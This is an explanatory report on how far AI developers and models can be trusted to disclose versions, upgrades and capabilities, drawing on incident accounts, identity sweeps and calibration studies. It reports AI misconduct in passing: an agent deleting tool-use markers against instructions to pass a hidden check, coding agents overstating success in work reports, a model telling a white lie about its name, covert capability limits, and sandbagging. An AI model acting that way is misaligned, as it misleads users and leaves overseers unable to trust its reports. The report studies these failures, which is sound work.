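# Can AI systems and their developers be trusted to disclose upgrades and capabilities?

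## What there is to disclose, and who can disclose it

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by running its input through calculations that use billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A few companies train the strongest models and change them often, and almost nobody else can look inside them. Most people use a model over the internet, through a chat app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. They learn about a model's abilities, and about changes to it, from the model's answers about itself, the documents its developer publishes, and the findings of outsiders who test it. Businesses rely on these reports to build products and governments rely on them to judge dangers, so it matters how far each kind of report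 can be trusted.

Suppose a business has built a programming assistant on the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit from the developer Anthropic. At the end of March 2026 the assistant begins to repeat itself, choose odd tools and lose track of why it made an edit, though nobody at the business has changed anything. Someone asks the model what has changed. The reply can hardly be informative, because the model produces it from its weights and the text it has been given, and neither contains a record of what Anthropic's engineers did last week. The business therefore writes to Anthropic to find out.

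The fault in this hypothetical case really happened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its programming tool Claude Code and two related products, including the Agent SDK, to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model works before answering, from high to medium, because the longest waits made the screen look frozen. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but a bug discarded it again at every later turn. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, and coding quality fell.

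For several weeks Anthropic could not have given the business a correct answer either. Its staff began investigating complaints in early March, but at first they could not reproduce the faults in their own use of the product or in tests. Some employees were running a different build from the public one. Even on the public build, an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed hid the March 26 bug in most sessions. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible. It published its account on April 23, after reversing all three changes.

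### What an upgrade can consist of

For the purposes of disclosure, an upgrade is any change that alters what a system can do, including a change for the worse. The most obvious kind is a new model with new weights, which usually arrives with a new name and an announcement, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in ChatGPT in July 2026.

A developer can also train a model further and keep the name. An October 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a log of changes to ChatGPT, reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress more accurately, and the model was still called GPT-5 Instant afterwards. Three months later OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality by rewriting its system prompt, the text that an operator (whoever runs or deploys the system) places before the user's conversation. This text often includes the model's name, and it can affect ability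 as well as manner. Anthropic's instruction of April 16 was a system prompt line that set a limit of 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop.

An AI system's ability also depends on its tools and on how much computation goes into each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the technical listing for its flagship model, lists five levels of reasoning effort and ten tools that operators can choose from, including web search, a code interpreter and control of a computer. One business may use the model at the lowest effort with no tools, and another at the highest effort with all ten. Both can truthfully say that they use GPT-6 Astra, though their systems differ considerably in ability.

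A name may also cover several models, with software called a router choosing which one answers. Since March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking have received answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Anthropic switches models for safety reasons. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, automated checks called classifiers scan every request to Claude Opus 5.5, and if one flags a risky cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. The classifiers also scan files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger the switch.

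Some changes are even harder to see. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) lists several that a provider might make behind an API: switching to a variant with a different number of parameters, storing the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), or adding control vectors, which nudge a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Outsiders can learn of an unannounced change, or silent update, only by measuring.

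Confusion can also arise when two names refer to nearly the same system. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* describes it as a public version of Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards.

### Snapshots and aliases

Developers deal with part of this problem by offering snapshots, which are dated, supposedly fixed versions of a model. An operator can request a snapshot by its exact name to keep a product behaving the same way. An alias, by contrast, is a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time.

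You can't tell from the form of a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its names with that generation. Anthropic says in *Model IDs and versioning* that people commonly mistake the newer names for aliases. In its *Changelog* for operators, OpenAI calls "chat-latest" a snapshot but promises in the same entry to update the underlying model regularly. In June 2026 that name pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT. In August OpenAI redefined it as the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers, changing both the model and the rule for choosing it.

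Google switches model names ending in "latest" to the new model with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. It tells operators that its "stable" names "usually don't change". People who use a chat app have less control than any operator. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, conversations begun with it continued on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4.

Even a real snapshot fixes only part of the system. Anthropic guarantees that the weights will stay the same for the lifetime of a model ID, but the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the model's probabilities, can all change. Anthropic is candid that an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause if a pinned model starts behaving differently. An operator can therefore cite the correct version number, have the provider confirm it, and still not know why its product has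 changed.

### Why a capability is harder to disclose

A developer assigns a model's version number but has to discover its capabilities by testing. Training logs don't record, for example, whether a model can find security holes in banking software, so someone has to give it that task and see if it succeeds. Success is good evidence that the model has the ability, at least under the test conditions. Failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or the right files.

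Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and the Claude Code affair includes an example. The March 26 bug had passed several human and automated reviews. Anthropic later had two of its models review the code again, this time with the other repositories they needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then began working to give its review tool access to more repositories. Whether Claude can catch a bug like this depends on the model version and the context it is given.

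It also depends on the harness, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes a harness with a setting that lets Opus 4.8 answer when Claude Fable 5's safety classifier declines a request. If that happens during a test, the score reported for Fable 5 partly measures Opus 4.8. With the setting off, the score partly reflects how often the classifier refuses. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell which one the tester made.

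Developers usually report their own test results in a system card, a document that sets out a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared on June 9, and by June 11 it had a list of corrections. One small correction concerned Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. The first edition listed maximum effort as Fable 5's best setting, but the model had done best at high effort. The corrected result shows that more computation doesn't always produce the best performance, and that the developer has to search for the settings that do.

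That search has no natural end. Months after release, someone may find a better prompt or connect a new tool, and the model will then do things its system card does not mention, even though its weights have not changed. Problems can also surface after release. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. A model may also underperform on purpose when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. So a developer who writes that a model cannot do something is reporting on its tests, and the reliability of that statement depends largely on the effort that went into them.

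### Who can tell, and who needs to know

The system itself is the easiest source to ask, and developers sometimes vouch for its answers. In October 2025, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked". A model can report this if the software around it supplies the information.

The developer has far more information, including the training records, the test results and the settings of the live service. Only the developer can routinely see internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before a public release or without one. Outsiders have to work with the information they can get. They include academic researchers, government institutes, journalists and, as the Claude Code case showed, customers with a complaint and a reproducible example.

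These sources serve audiences with different needs. An operator needs to know exactly which version it is using, what will change and when, early enough to retest its product. Dima and colleagues explain why retesting is laborious. Operators tune their prompts to one model, and small changes in the model can break them. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next anyway, an operator must also repeat its tests many times to be sure that anything has changed. Developers do give notice of the largest changes. In its *Deprecations* policy, for instance, OpenAI commits to emailing affected customers before it retires a model.

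Governments care less about version numbers than about what a model could do if someone misused it or no one controlled it. This includes models deployed only inside the company that developed them, which no customer will test. But public agencies are also customers, so versions matter to them too. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, an essay from the nonprofit research group TAIRC, describes a hypothetical agency that evaluates a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. The provider may have updated the model, pointed an alias to a different version or revised a safety rule. The test may also be at fault, or the difference may be chance. Without a record of versions, the agency cannot tell what caused the difference or whether Friday's evidence still supports the decision it was about to make.

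The public mostly needs to know which model answered and whether anything held it back. How much people find out can depend on how they access the model. When a flagged request moves from Opus 5.5 to a weaker model in Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Over the API, requests switch automatically only if the operator sets this up. Anthropic then annotates the response it returns to the operator, who decides whether to tell customers.

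### Three questions to put to any report

How much any report about an AI system can be trusted depends on whether its source, human or AI, knows the truth, whether the source has reason to tell it, and whether anyone else can check the report. A report can fail on any one of these while doing well on the others.

On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4. If a customer had asked in the meantime whether Extended had changed, OpenAI would presumably have said no in good faith, because it didn't know about the mistake. A user who had recorded how long the model thought before the change could have shown that this answer was wrong.

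Anthropic knew that Claude Fable 5 was limiting some of its answers, but had a motive not to tell users. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that at its release the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI, with no sign to the user that it was holding back. Anthropic's reason for hiding the limits, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one takes longer to get right. Although users could not see the limits in the product, Anthropic had described them in a paragraph of its 319-page system card, which provided a check, if a clumsy one. Critics found the paragraph within hours, and Anthropic apologised and made the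 limits visible.

The third kind of failure can happen even when the developer makes no mistake and conceals nothing. In February 2026 OpenAI told operators that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster over the API and that the weights were unchanged. OpenAI was in a position to know, and it had good reason to be accurate because it sells snapshots on the promise that they stay the same. Any customer could confirm the speed gain by timing the responses. But customers could check the claim about the weights only by comparing new answers with old ones, and similar answers do not prove that the weights are identical.

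## What models say when asked which version they are

A customer who can't inspect a model's weights can still ask the model which version it is. The reply is usually fluent and confident, whether or not it is right. Any name the model gives must come from its weights or the text it has been given.

### Where the name comes from

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a large collection of books, articles and websites. Nearly all of that text is older than the model, so it includes plenty about earlier AI systems and almost nothing about this one, which may not have a name yet. A model that learned nothing further about itself would tend to use whatever name AI assistants usually have in its training text. For some time after 2022, that name was ChatGPT. A reader commenting on *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a 2026 post on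 the forum LessWrong, says that some models trained on text from before 2022 claim to be Siri or Alexa.

The developer then trains the model further on example conversations (fine-tuning), some of which can teach it the right name. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, attribute wrong names mainly to poor fine-tuning. Users of Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, apparently once got it to say that OpenAI had developed it. When Li and colleagues later tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same reply, which named Spark and iFlytek. Presumably iFlytek had trained it to give this reply or put the reply in a prompt.

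The name a model learns in training can also go out of date. Its weights can't contain a name that the company chooses after training ends, and if the company sells the same weights under two names, nothing in the weights can indicate which name applies.

The system prompt can override all of this. If the operator's software writes the model's current name there, the model can repeat it, and the answer is as reliable as the software.

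Without that help, models identify their family, such as GPT or Claude, much more reliably than their version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 320 trials with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models gave the right family in 314 trials and the exact model name in none. Family names last for years and appear often in training text, but version numbers are new with each release, which is probably why GPT-4 sometimes called itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when users asked over the API. An operator who had just upgraded from GPT-3.5 could have taken that answer to mean the upgrade had failed.

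### How often models give the wrong name

*Some models don't identify with their official name* used Claude to run 32 prompts on each of 102 models to see how common this is. The prompts were sent without a system prompt through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Most asked about identity in English or Chinese ("What is your name?"), some were greetings such as "hi", and one asked the model to confirm its official name. A script searched about 5,700 replies, including any visible reasoning, for the names of other models and companies.

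Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT, and its written reasoning included "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly." Claude Sonnet 4.6 misidentified itself only in Chinese, claiming to be ChatGPT on one prompt and to come from DeepSeek on another.

According to the post's summary, 36 models named a different model on at least one prompt, but its results section gives 38, which fits its count of 64 models that were always right. One wrong answer in 56 calls was enough for a model to be counted, and the rates of naming a different model varied widely, from 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale to 39% for Kimi K2.5 and 16% for DeepSeek V3. The keyword search used to find these claims can mistake a passing mention for a claim, and a provider behind OpenRouter may have altered a model without telling anyone.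 The author left out 25 more models, including Grok 4, because every available provider added a hidden system prompt, which could have supplied a name or masked one.

A later sweep, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, covered 190 models in eight languages and used a language model instead of a keyword search to judge the answers. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. A few models rarely named the right family. Accuracy also varied with the language of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 made mistakes only in Chinese, while the Qwen2.5 models made none in Chinese and many in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Opus 4.8 also gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud service than directly from Anthropic, and the post doesn't explain why.

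This sweep counted only wrong family names as errors. Opus 4.8 would have passed if it had called itself Opus 4, although that is the error that matters to someone trying to detect an upgrade.

### Whether a wrong name is evidence of copying

A wrong name is not enough to show that one model was trained on another's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, along with DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 accounts. In the larger sweep, when three versions of Kimi K2 gave a wrong name, it was Claude's at least 95% of the time, which fits the accusation. But Claude claims to be DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese, and the same reasoning would imply that Anthropic trained Claude on both. It seems likelier that Chinese text about AI assistants is often about those two, and that Claude picked up the association.

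In 2024, Li and colleagues asked 27 models up to 77 questions each, stopping at a model's first error about its identity. Seven models made errors, most often by naming the wrong creator. To check whether these models were derived from the ones they had claimed to be, the researchers compared how often each model and its supposed original used different parts of speech. They could compare only six of the seven, because the other had no API. Two versions of the same model, GPT2-large and GPT2-xl, had similar results on this measure, while the six models differed widely from their supposed originals. Li and colleagues therefore attributed the errors to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods.

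Comparing how models write is a fair test of whether a company is reselling ChatGPT under its own label. It can't rule out distillation, because a model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers may still write differently from ChatGPT. The measure was also inconsistent, since some pairs of models wrote alike on one set of questions but differently on another.

Developers seem able to train away most of the errors models make about their identity, whatever the cause. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid identity questions in stories, unrelated questions and pictures to get past rehearsed answers. MiniMax-M2.5 claimed outright to be another model in 82% of conversations. Kimi's rate fell from 61% to 11% between K2.5 and K2.6, and Qwen's from 74% to 14% between 3.5-Plus and 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect, but did not confirm, that the developers strengthened their training on identity. If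 they're right, a correct name is mainly evidence that the developer worked on that answer.

### Whether a model can recognise its own writing

A model could in principle identify itself by its style. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each then judged every text in two ways, by answering whether it had written the text and by picking the author from a list of all ten models.

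When asked whether they had written a text, the ten models were right an average of 82% of the time on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, but always answering no would have been right 90% of the time. When they had to pick the author, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their picks went to GPT and Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning ruled out GPT-5 as the author because it "isn't released yet", which shows how outdated training text can mislead a model even when its own name is on the list.

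Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that models notice tampering with their own written reasoning about as well as tampering with another model's. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that 13 of 25 models internally mark the assistant's side of a conversation as their own, but the mark depends on the assistant role, regardless of which model wrote the text. If a service switches models halfway through a conversation, the new model may well treat the old one's answers as its own.

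### Whether a model admits to being an AI

It should be far easier for a model to report that it is an AI than to report its version, since being an AI is true of every model and never goes out of date. To test this, UK AISI's *RealityTest* (2026) asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say in an ambiguous conversation, such as a customer service chat, to find out whether they were talking to a human. They supplied 3,152 questions in five languages. Only 31% asked outright. Others tried indirect questions, such as "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?"

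In the main test, the researchers put only the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models. A system prompt gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, but no instruction on whether to admit to being an AI. Another model graded the replies. Only a plain admission counted, so an evasive reply scored no better than a claim to be human.

Rates of admission ranged from 8% to 92% among text models and from 10% to 57% among speech models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 13% and its later GPT-5.1 a rate of 86%. Among text models, the wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation and the choice of model for 18%, so a user who gets an evasive answer might get a straight one by rephrasing the question.

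The researchers then varied the instructions given to the three best text models and the three best speech models. With no assigned role, these models admitted to being an AI in 75% to 91% of replies. With a role, the range fell to 52% to 78%. When the researchers added the sentence "Never say you are AI", it fell to between 3% and 27%, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from close to 90% to below 5%. A model's answer therefore depends heavily on the operator's instructions, even for a question as basic as whether it is an AI.

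### Error, persona or lie

A model's false answer about its identity can be an honest error, a persona the operator assigned, or a lie, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

Kimi K2.5's claim to be Claude looks like an honest error. Nothing in the conversation contradicted it, and the model's written reasoning gave the same wrong name as its answer. When the 102-model sweep's author asked Kimi how it would respond if told its real name, it wrote in one reply that it couldn't "inspect my own source code or weights to verify my identity".

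A customer service bot that calls itself Marcus because of an instruction in its system prompt is playing a persona. This can be harmless, for example when someone has knowingly chosen an AI companion with a human name. But if a customer sincerely asks whether the bot is human and it says yes, the customer has been deceived, and the operator who wrote the instruction is the first to blame.

A model lies if it has the right answer available and gives a false one in order to mislead. Its written reasoning offers some evidence of whether it did this, though the reasoning may not fully explain the answer. In *The Aria Test*, users addressed models by a wrong name, Aria. One model, Ernie 5.0, noted in its reasoning that the user might have confused it with another model, considered correcting them, and decided to go along with the name to keep the user comfortable, which is closer to a white lie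 than to an error.

When a model gives the wrong version, anyone who controls the system prompt can remove it and ask again to see whether the answer came from an assigned persona or was the model's error, but a customer using somebody else's chatbot can't run this test.

### Agents that change themselves

An agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps) may be able to upgrade itself. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes agents, built on the OpenClaw framework, that can edit the file that sets out their identity, manage their own memory and write new tools. Such an agent is more likely to report a change correctly because it made the change and may still have a record of it.

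Direct measurements of how accurately agents report such edits are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary programming work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents did, and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Among a separate set of claims that agents withdrew when users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent reported that it had repaired a database when it had edited the code but written a routine that discarded every command it was supposed to run. *MCAIR* (2026), which studies false reports of completed work, treats them as a mismatch with the record and not as evidence of intent to deceive.

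An agent's stated reason for an edit is a poor guide to what the edit did. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed 145 changes logged by the Darwin Godel Machine, a system that rewrites coding agents after they fail at tasks. For each change, one model diagnosed a failed task and proposed an improvement, and an agent carried it out. The revised agents solved 8.3% of the tasks that had prompted the changes and 11.6% of the other tasks their predecessors had failed. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the edits were better at fixing the failures that prompted them than at fixing other failures.

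The agent may also be able to edit the evidence. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to have the system fix a fault in which agents wrote as if they had used a tool when they had not. A hidden check looked for markers that the software inserted whenever an agent used a tool. One agent removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and scored highly without fixing the fault.

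Changes to the weights are harder still for a model to report. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes models trained to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Training raised compliance from 4% to 90%, but the models' score for listing the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) reports some success, in two proof-of-concept settings, with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that lets a model describe how fine-tuning changed it. But only someone with access to the weights can attach the adapter, so customers of a closed model cannot use it.

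### What an operator can check instead

An operator can identify a model more reliably from the API response than by asking the model. APIs commonly return the model's name in a field separate from the text. The provider's software fills in that field, so the model's confusion about its version can't affect it. The operator can log the field for every request, along with the system prompt, tools and settings in use.

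Operators can copy two other precautions from the 190-model sweep. It used one fixed provider for each model, with automatic switching turned off. It also checked for hidden prompts by sending a very short message, such as "hi", and looking at how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the provider counted. More than about ten suggested that the provider had added its own text.

With agents, the operator should keep past versions of the prompt, memory and tools where the agent can't alter them. Such records make automatic checks possible. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the log of its work, and it scored 93% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. But a record of a change doesn't always show its effect. In interviews for *MemoSync* (2026), eleven developers said they could not tell whether an agent had used, ignored or misapplied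 a particular memory. Undoing a change may not undo its effects either. In a pilot experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), restoring an agent's original description of itself did not restore its earlier behaviour, possibly because of memories it had formed in the meantime.

The model name a service returns is still only the provider's claim. A dishonest reseller could answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered and return the ordered model's name. Even an honest provider's identifier may fix only the model's weights, as Anthropic's does, and not the software around them. An operator who suspects either problem has to test the outputs.

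## How well models predict what they can do

An operator who knows which model they are using still has to decide which tasks to give it. A version number is little help, and testing the model on every task in advance would take about as much work as doing the tasks. The operator could instead ask the model how likely it is to succeed. If the answers were accurate, they would also give the operator an easy way to notice an upgrade, because a model that had improved at a task would predict a higher chance of success.

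### Overconfidence and ranking

A model is well calibrated if it succeeds as often as it predicts, completing about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Overconfidence is the mean predicted probability of success minus the actual success rate. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the predictions rank tasks. It is the probability that a randomly chosen task the model solved got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

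Suppose a model predicts its chances of completing four tasks as 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and then completes only the first and third. Its mean prediction is 0.8 and its success rate is 0.5, so its overconfidence is 0.30. AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher prediction, with ties counted as half. Of the four pairs here, three meet that condition and one is a tie (the two tasks at 0.8), so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. The model is good at ranking tasks by how likely it is to complete them, but its predictions are much too high on average.

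An operator who keeps records can correct for consistent overconfidence. If the model always overstates its chances by 0.30, a forecast of 0.8 means about 0.5. The operator can't make a similar correction when the model is poor at ranking tasks by its chance of success, because the forecasts then don't show which tasks to withhold. The correction for overconfidence also applies to only one version of the model. After an upgrade, the operator needs new records to know whether 0.30 is still the right amount to subtract.

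### Forecasts before a single attempt

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured both quantities in three experiments. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. The researchers showed a model each task and asked it to estimate, before solving it, the percentage chance that it would succeed in one attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would have very serious consequences. In a separate step, the model attempted every task.

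Barkan and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They switched off the hidden reasoning that newer models can do before they answer, because a model could otherwise have solved the task first and then presented the result as a prediction.

Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. GPT and Llama models with greater general ability were not consistently better on either measure. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose. Their ranking seemed to improve too, but most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several GPT and Llama models. An upgrade can therefore make a model better at programming without making it better at predicting which programs it will get right.

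### Learning from costly failures

The second experiment tested whether models learn from the results when they misjudge their abilities. Each model played a contractor that received nine offers of programming work in a row. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the conversation, and the model was instructed to treat any contract it had accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence.

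Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed. They used all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine places, so half of the offers were for solvable tasks. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would earn nothing on average, while one that perfectly predicted its own success would average 50 cents per offer.

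Every model stayed overconfident, even though its earlier failures were in the conversation. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the right proportion, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets.

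Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at telling good offers from bad ones, since its AUROC did not improve. Its ranking of offers was already better than chance, but this did not help while it accepted nearly every offer. Once it became more selective, the ranking began to improve its earnings.

The models' decisions were also consistent with their stated forecasts. Nearly all of each model's choices fit a cut-off on its stated probability, with the cut-off allowed to vary with the model's running profit. This is some evidence that the stated probabilities reflect the estimates the models acted on, and that the models lost money because their forecasts were too high rather than because they ignored them.

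However, the choice of tasks limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. Every original model could do the solvable tasks and none could do the others, so a contractor could have made the maximum profit by knowing what language models in general find hard, without knowing anything about itself in particular.

### Forecasts during a long task

Agents that take dozens of steps now do much paid work, and an agent that has read the code and tried a fix has more information for predicting its success than one that has only seen the request. The third experiment used 499 of the 500 faults from real software projects in SWE-bench Verified, leaving one out because of a technical problem. A model could make up to 70 tool calls on each task. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its work. Its instructions were that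 the accuracy of these estimates counted, not its success at the task.

All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, though Barkan and colleagues had expected forecasts to improve. The models' ranking of tasks by likelihood of success improved in the early steps and then fell below its starting level, because they quickly became confident on tasks they would complete and then slowly became confident on tasks they would fail. Of the ten entries, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and it was the weakest at the tasks. Most of the OpenAI models ranked tasks better as they went on. Models that used reasoning were about as accurate in their forecasts as the others or less so, though the researchers had expected reasoning to help.

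Somewhat newer models are also overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports true success rates on programming tasks of 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three overestimated success, whether they estimated it before the work, after it, or after an adversarial review of the finished result. In the paper's opening example, one agent gives a repair a 72% chance of success before any code exists, and another gives it 78% after checking the work partway through.

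An agent's AUROC can also overstate how well it notices that an attempt is failing. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88 when the comparison was between different chores, but AUROC over all steps fell to about 0.65 for both models when it was between attempts at the same chore. A rule that ignored the agent and gave later steps lower confidence did better, at 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.68 for the larger. These models are much weaker than current commercial ones, but an operator who wants to know when to step in needs any agent to notice that its current attempt is going wrong, not just to recognise an easy chore.

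### How people compare

People are often overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues didn't compare models with people, because paying programmers to do the same tasks would have cost too much. But they cite work by Cash and colleagues, who found that models' confidence was about as accurate as people's, or more accurate, on tasks involving trivia and hand-drawn pictures.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found models further behind. It tested 18 models, the newest from 2025, and gave a smaller set of questions to 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. One test sorts answers into ten bands by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the expected calibration error. In the four-task example above, the gaps are 0.1,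 0.3 and 0.7, and the weighted average is 0.35. This measure catches errors that overconfidence can miss, because a model that is too sure of some answers and too doubtful of others may have an overconfidence of zero.

In another test, the model gets a question and is then asked whether it knows how to solve it. It scores if it answers correctly and says it knows, or answers incorrectly and says it doesn't.

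The lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition, the category that includes calibration, and by 50.6% on self-awareness, which includes the test of admitted ignorance. The second figure needs some caution because human scores could vary on only one of the four self-awareness tests, admitted ignorance. The researchers dropped two of the others for people because the questions made no sense for humans, and after a pilot they fixed the human score at 100% on the third, recognising one's own writing. Metacognition also covers more than calibration, including a psychological questionnaire. The comparison supports the view that the typical model of 2025 judged its own knowledge worse than people do, but it is a poor measure of the size of the difference.

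### Whether a self-report is about the model giving it

A model can predict its own performance accurately without self-knowledge, just as a stranger can predict fairly well which sums a 12-year-old will get wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) uses controls designed to separate this general knowledge from self-knowledge.

The researchers used nine evaluations. One measured accuracy on exam questions, and the others measured behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, exploiting a scoring rule, lying under pressure or breaking an airline's rules to please a customer. Each evaluation had several conditions, such as different exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often each model answered correctly or showed the behaviour in each one. They then asked the model to predict those rates ("Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would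 you...?") and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measurements. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions follow the measured rates perfectly, and 0 means no relation. A model that gave the same answer for every condition scored 0.

The 12 entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered twice, once with reasoning off and once with it set to low. The main control asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If a model has special knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general.

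| What the prediction is based on | All nine evaluations | Exam accuracy | Airline rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| Its answer about itself, with the exact test items shown | +0.24 | +0.43 | +0.11 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, with the items shown | +0.28 | +0.40 | −0.09 |
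| Other models' answers about themselves, with the items shown | +0.35 | +0.62 | +0.24 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 | −0.09 |

Direct self-reports predicted almost nothing about a model's behaviour. Showing the model the exact items helped, but the general question did just as well, and the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be chance. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. The best predictor was the average of what the other models had done, which doesn't require asking the model anything.

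Models also showed no special insight into themselves when given their own record. When they saw their measured rates in some conditions and predicted the rest, the correlation was +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached +0.28.

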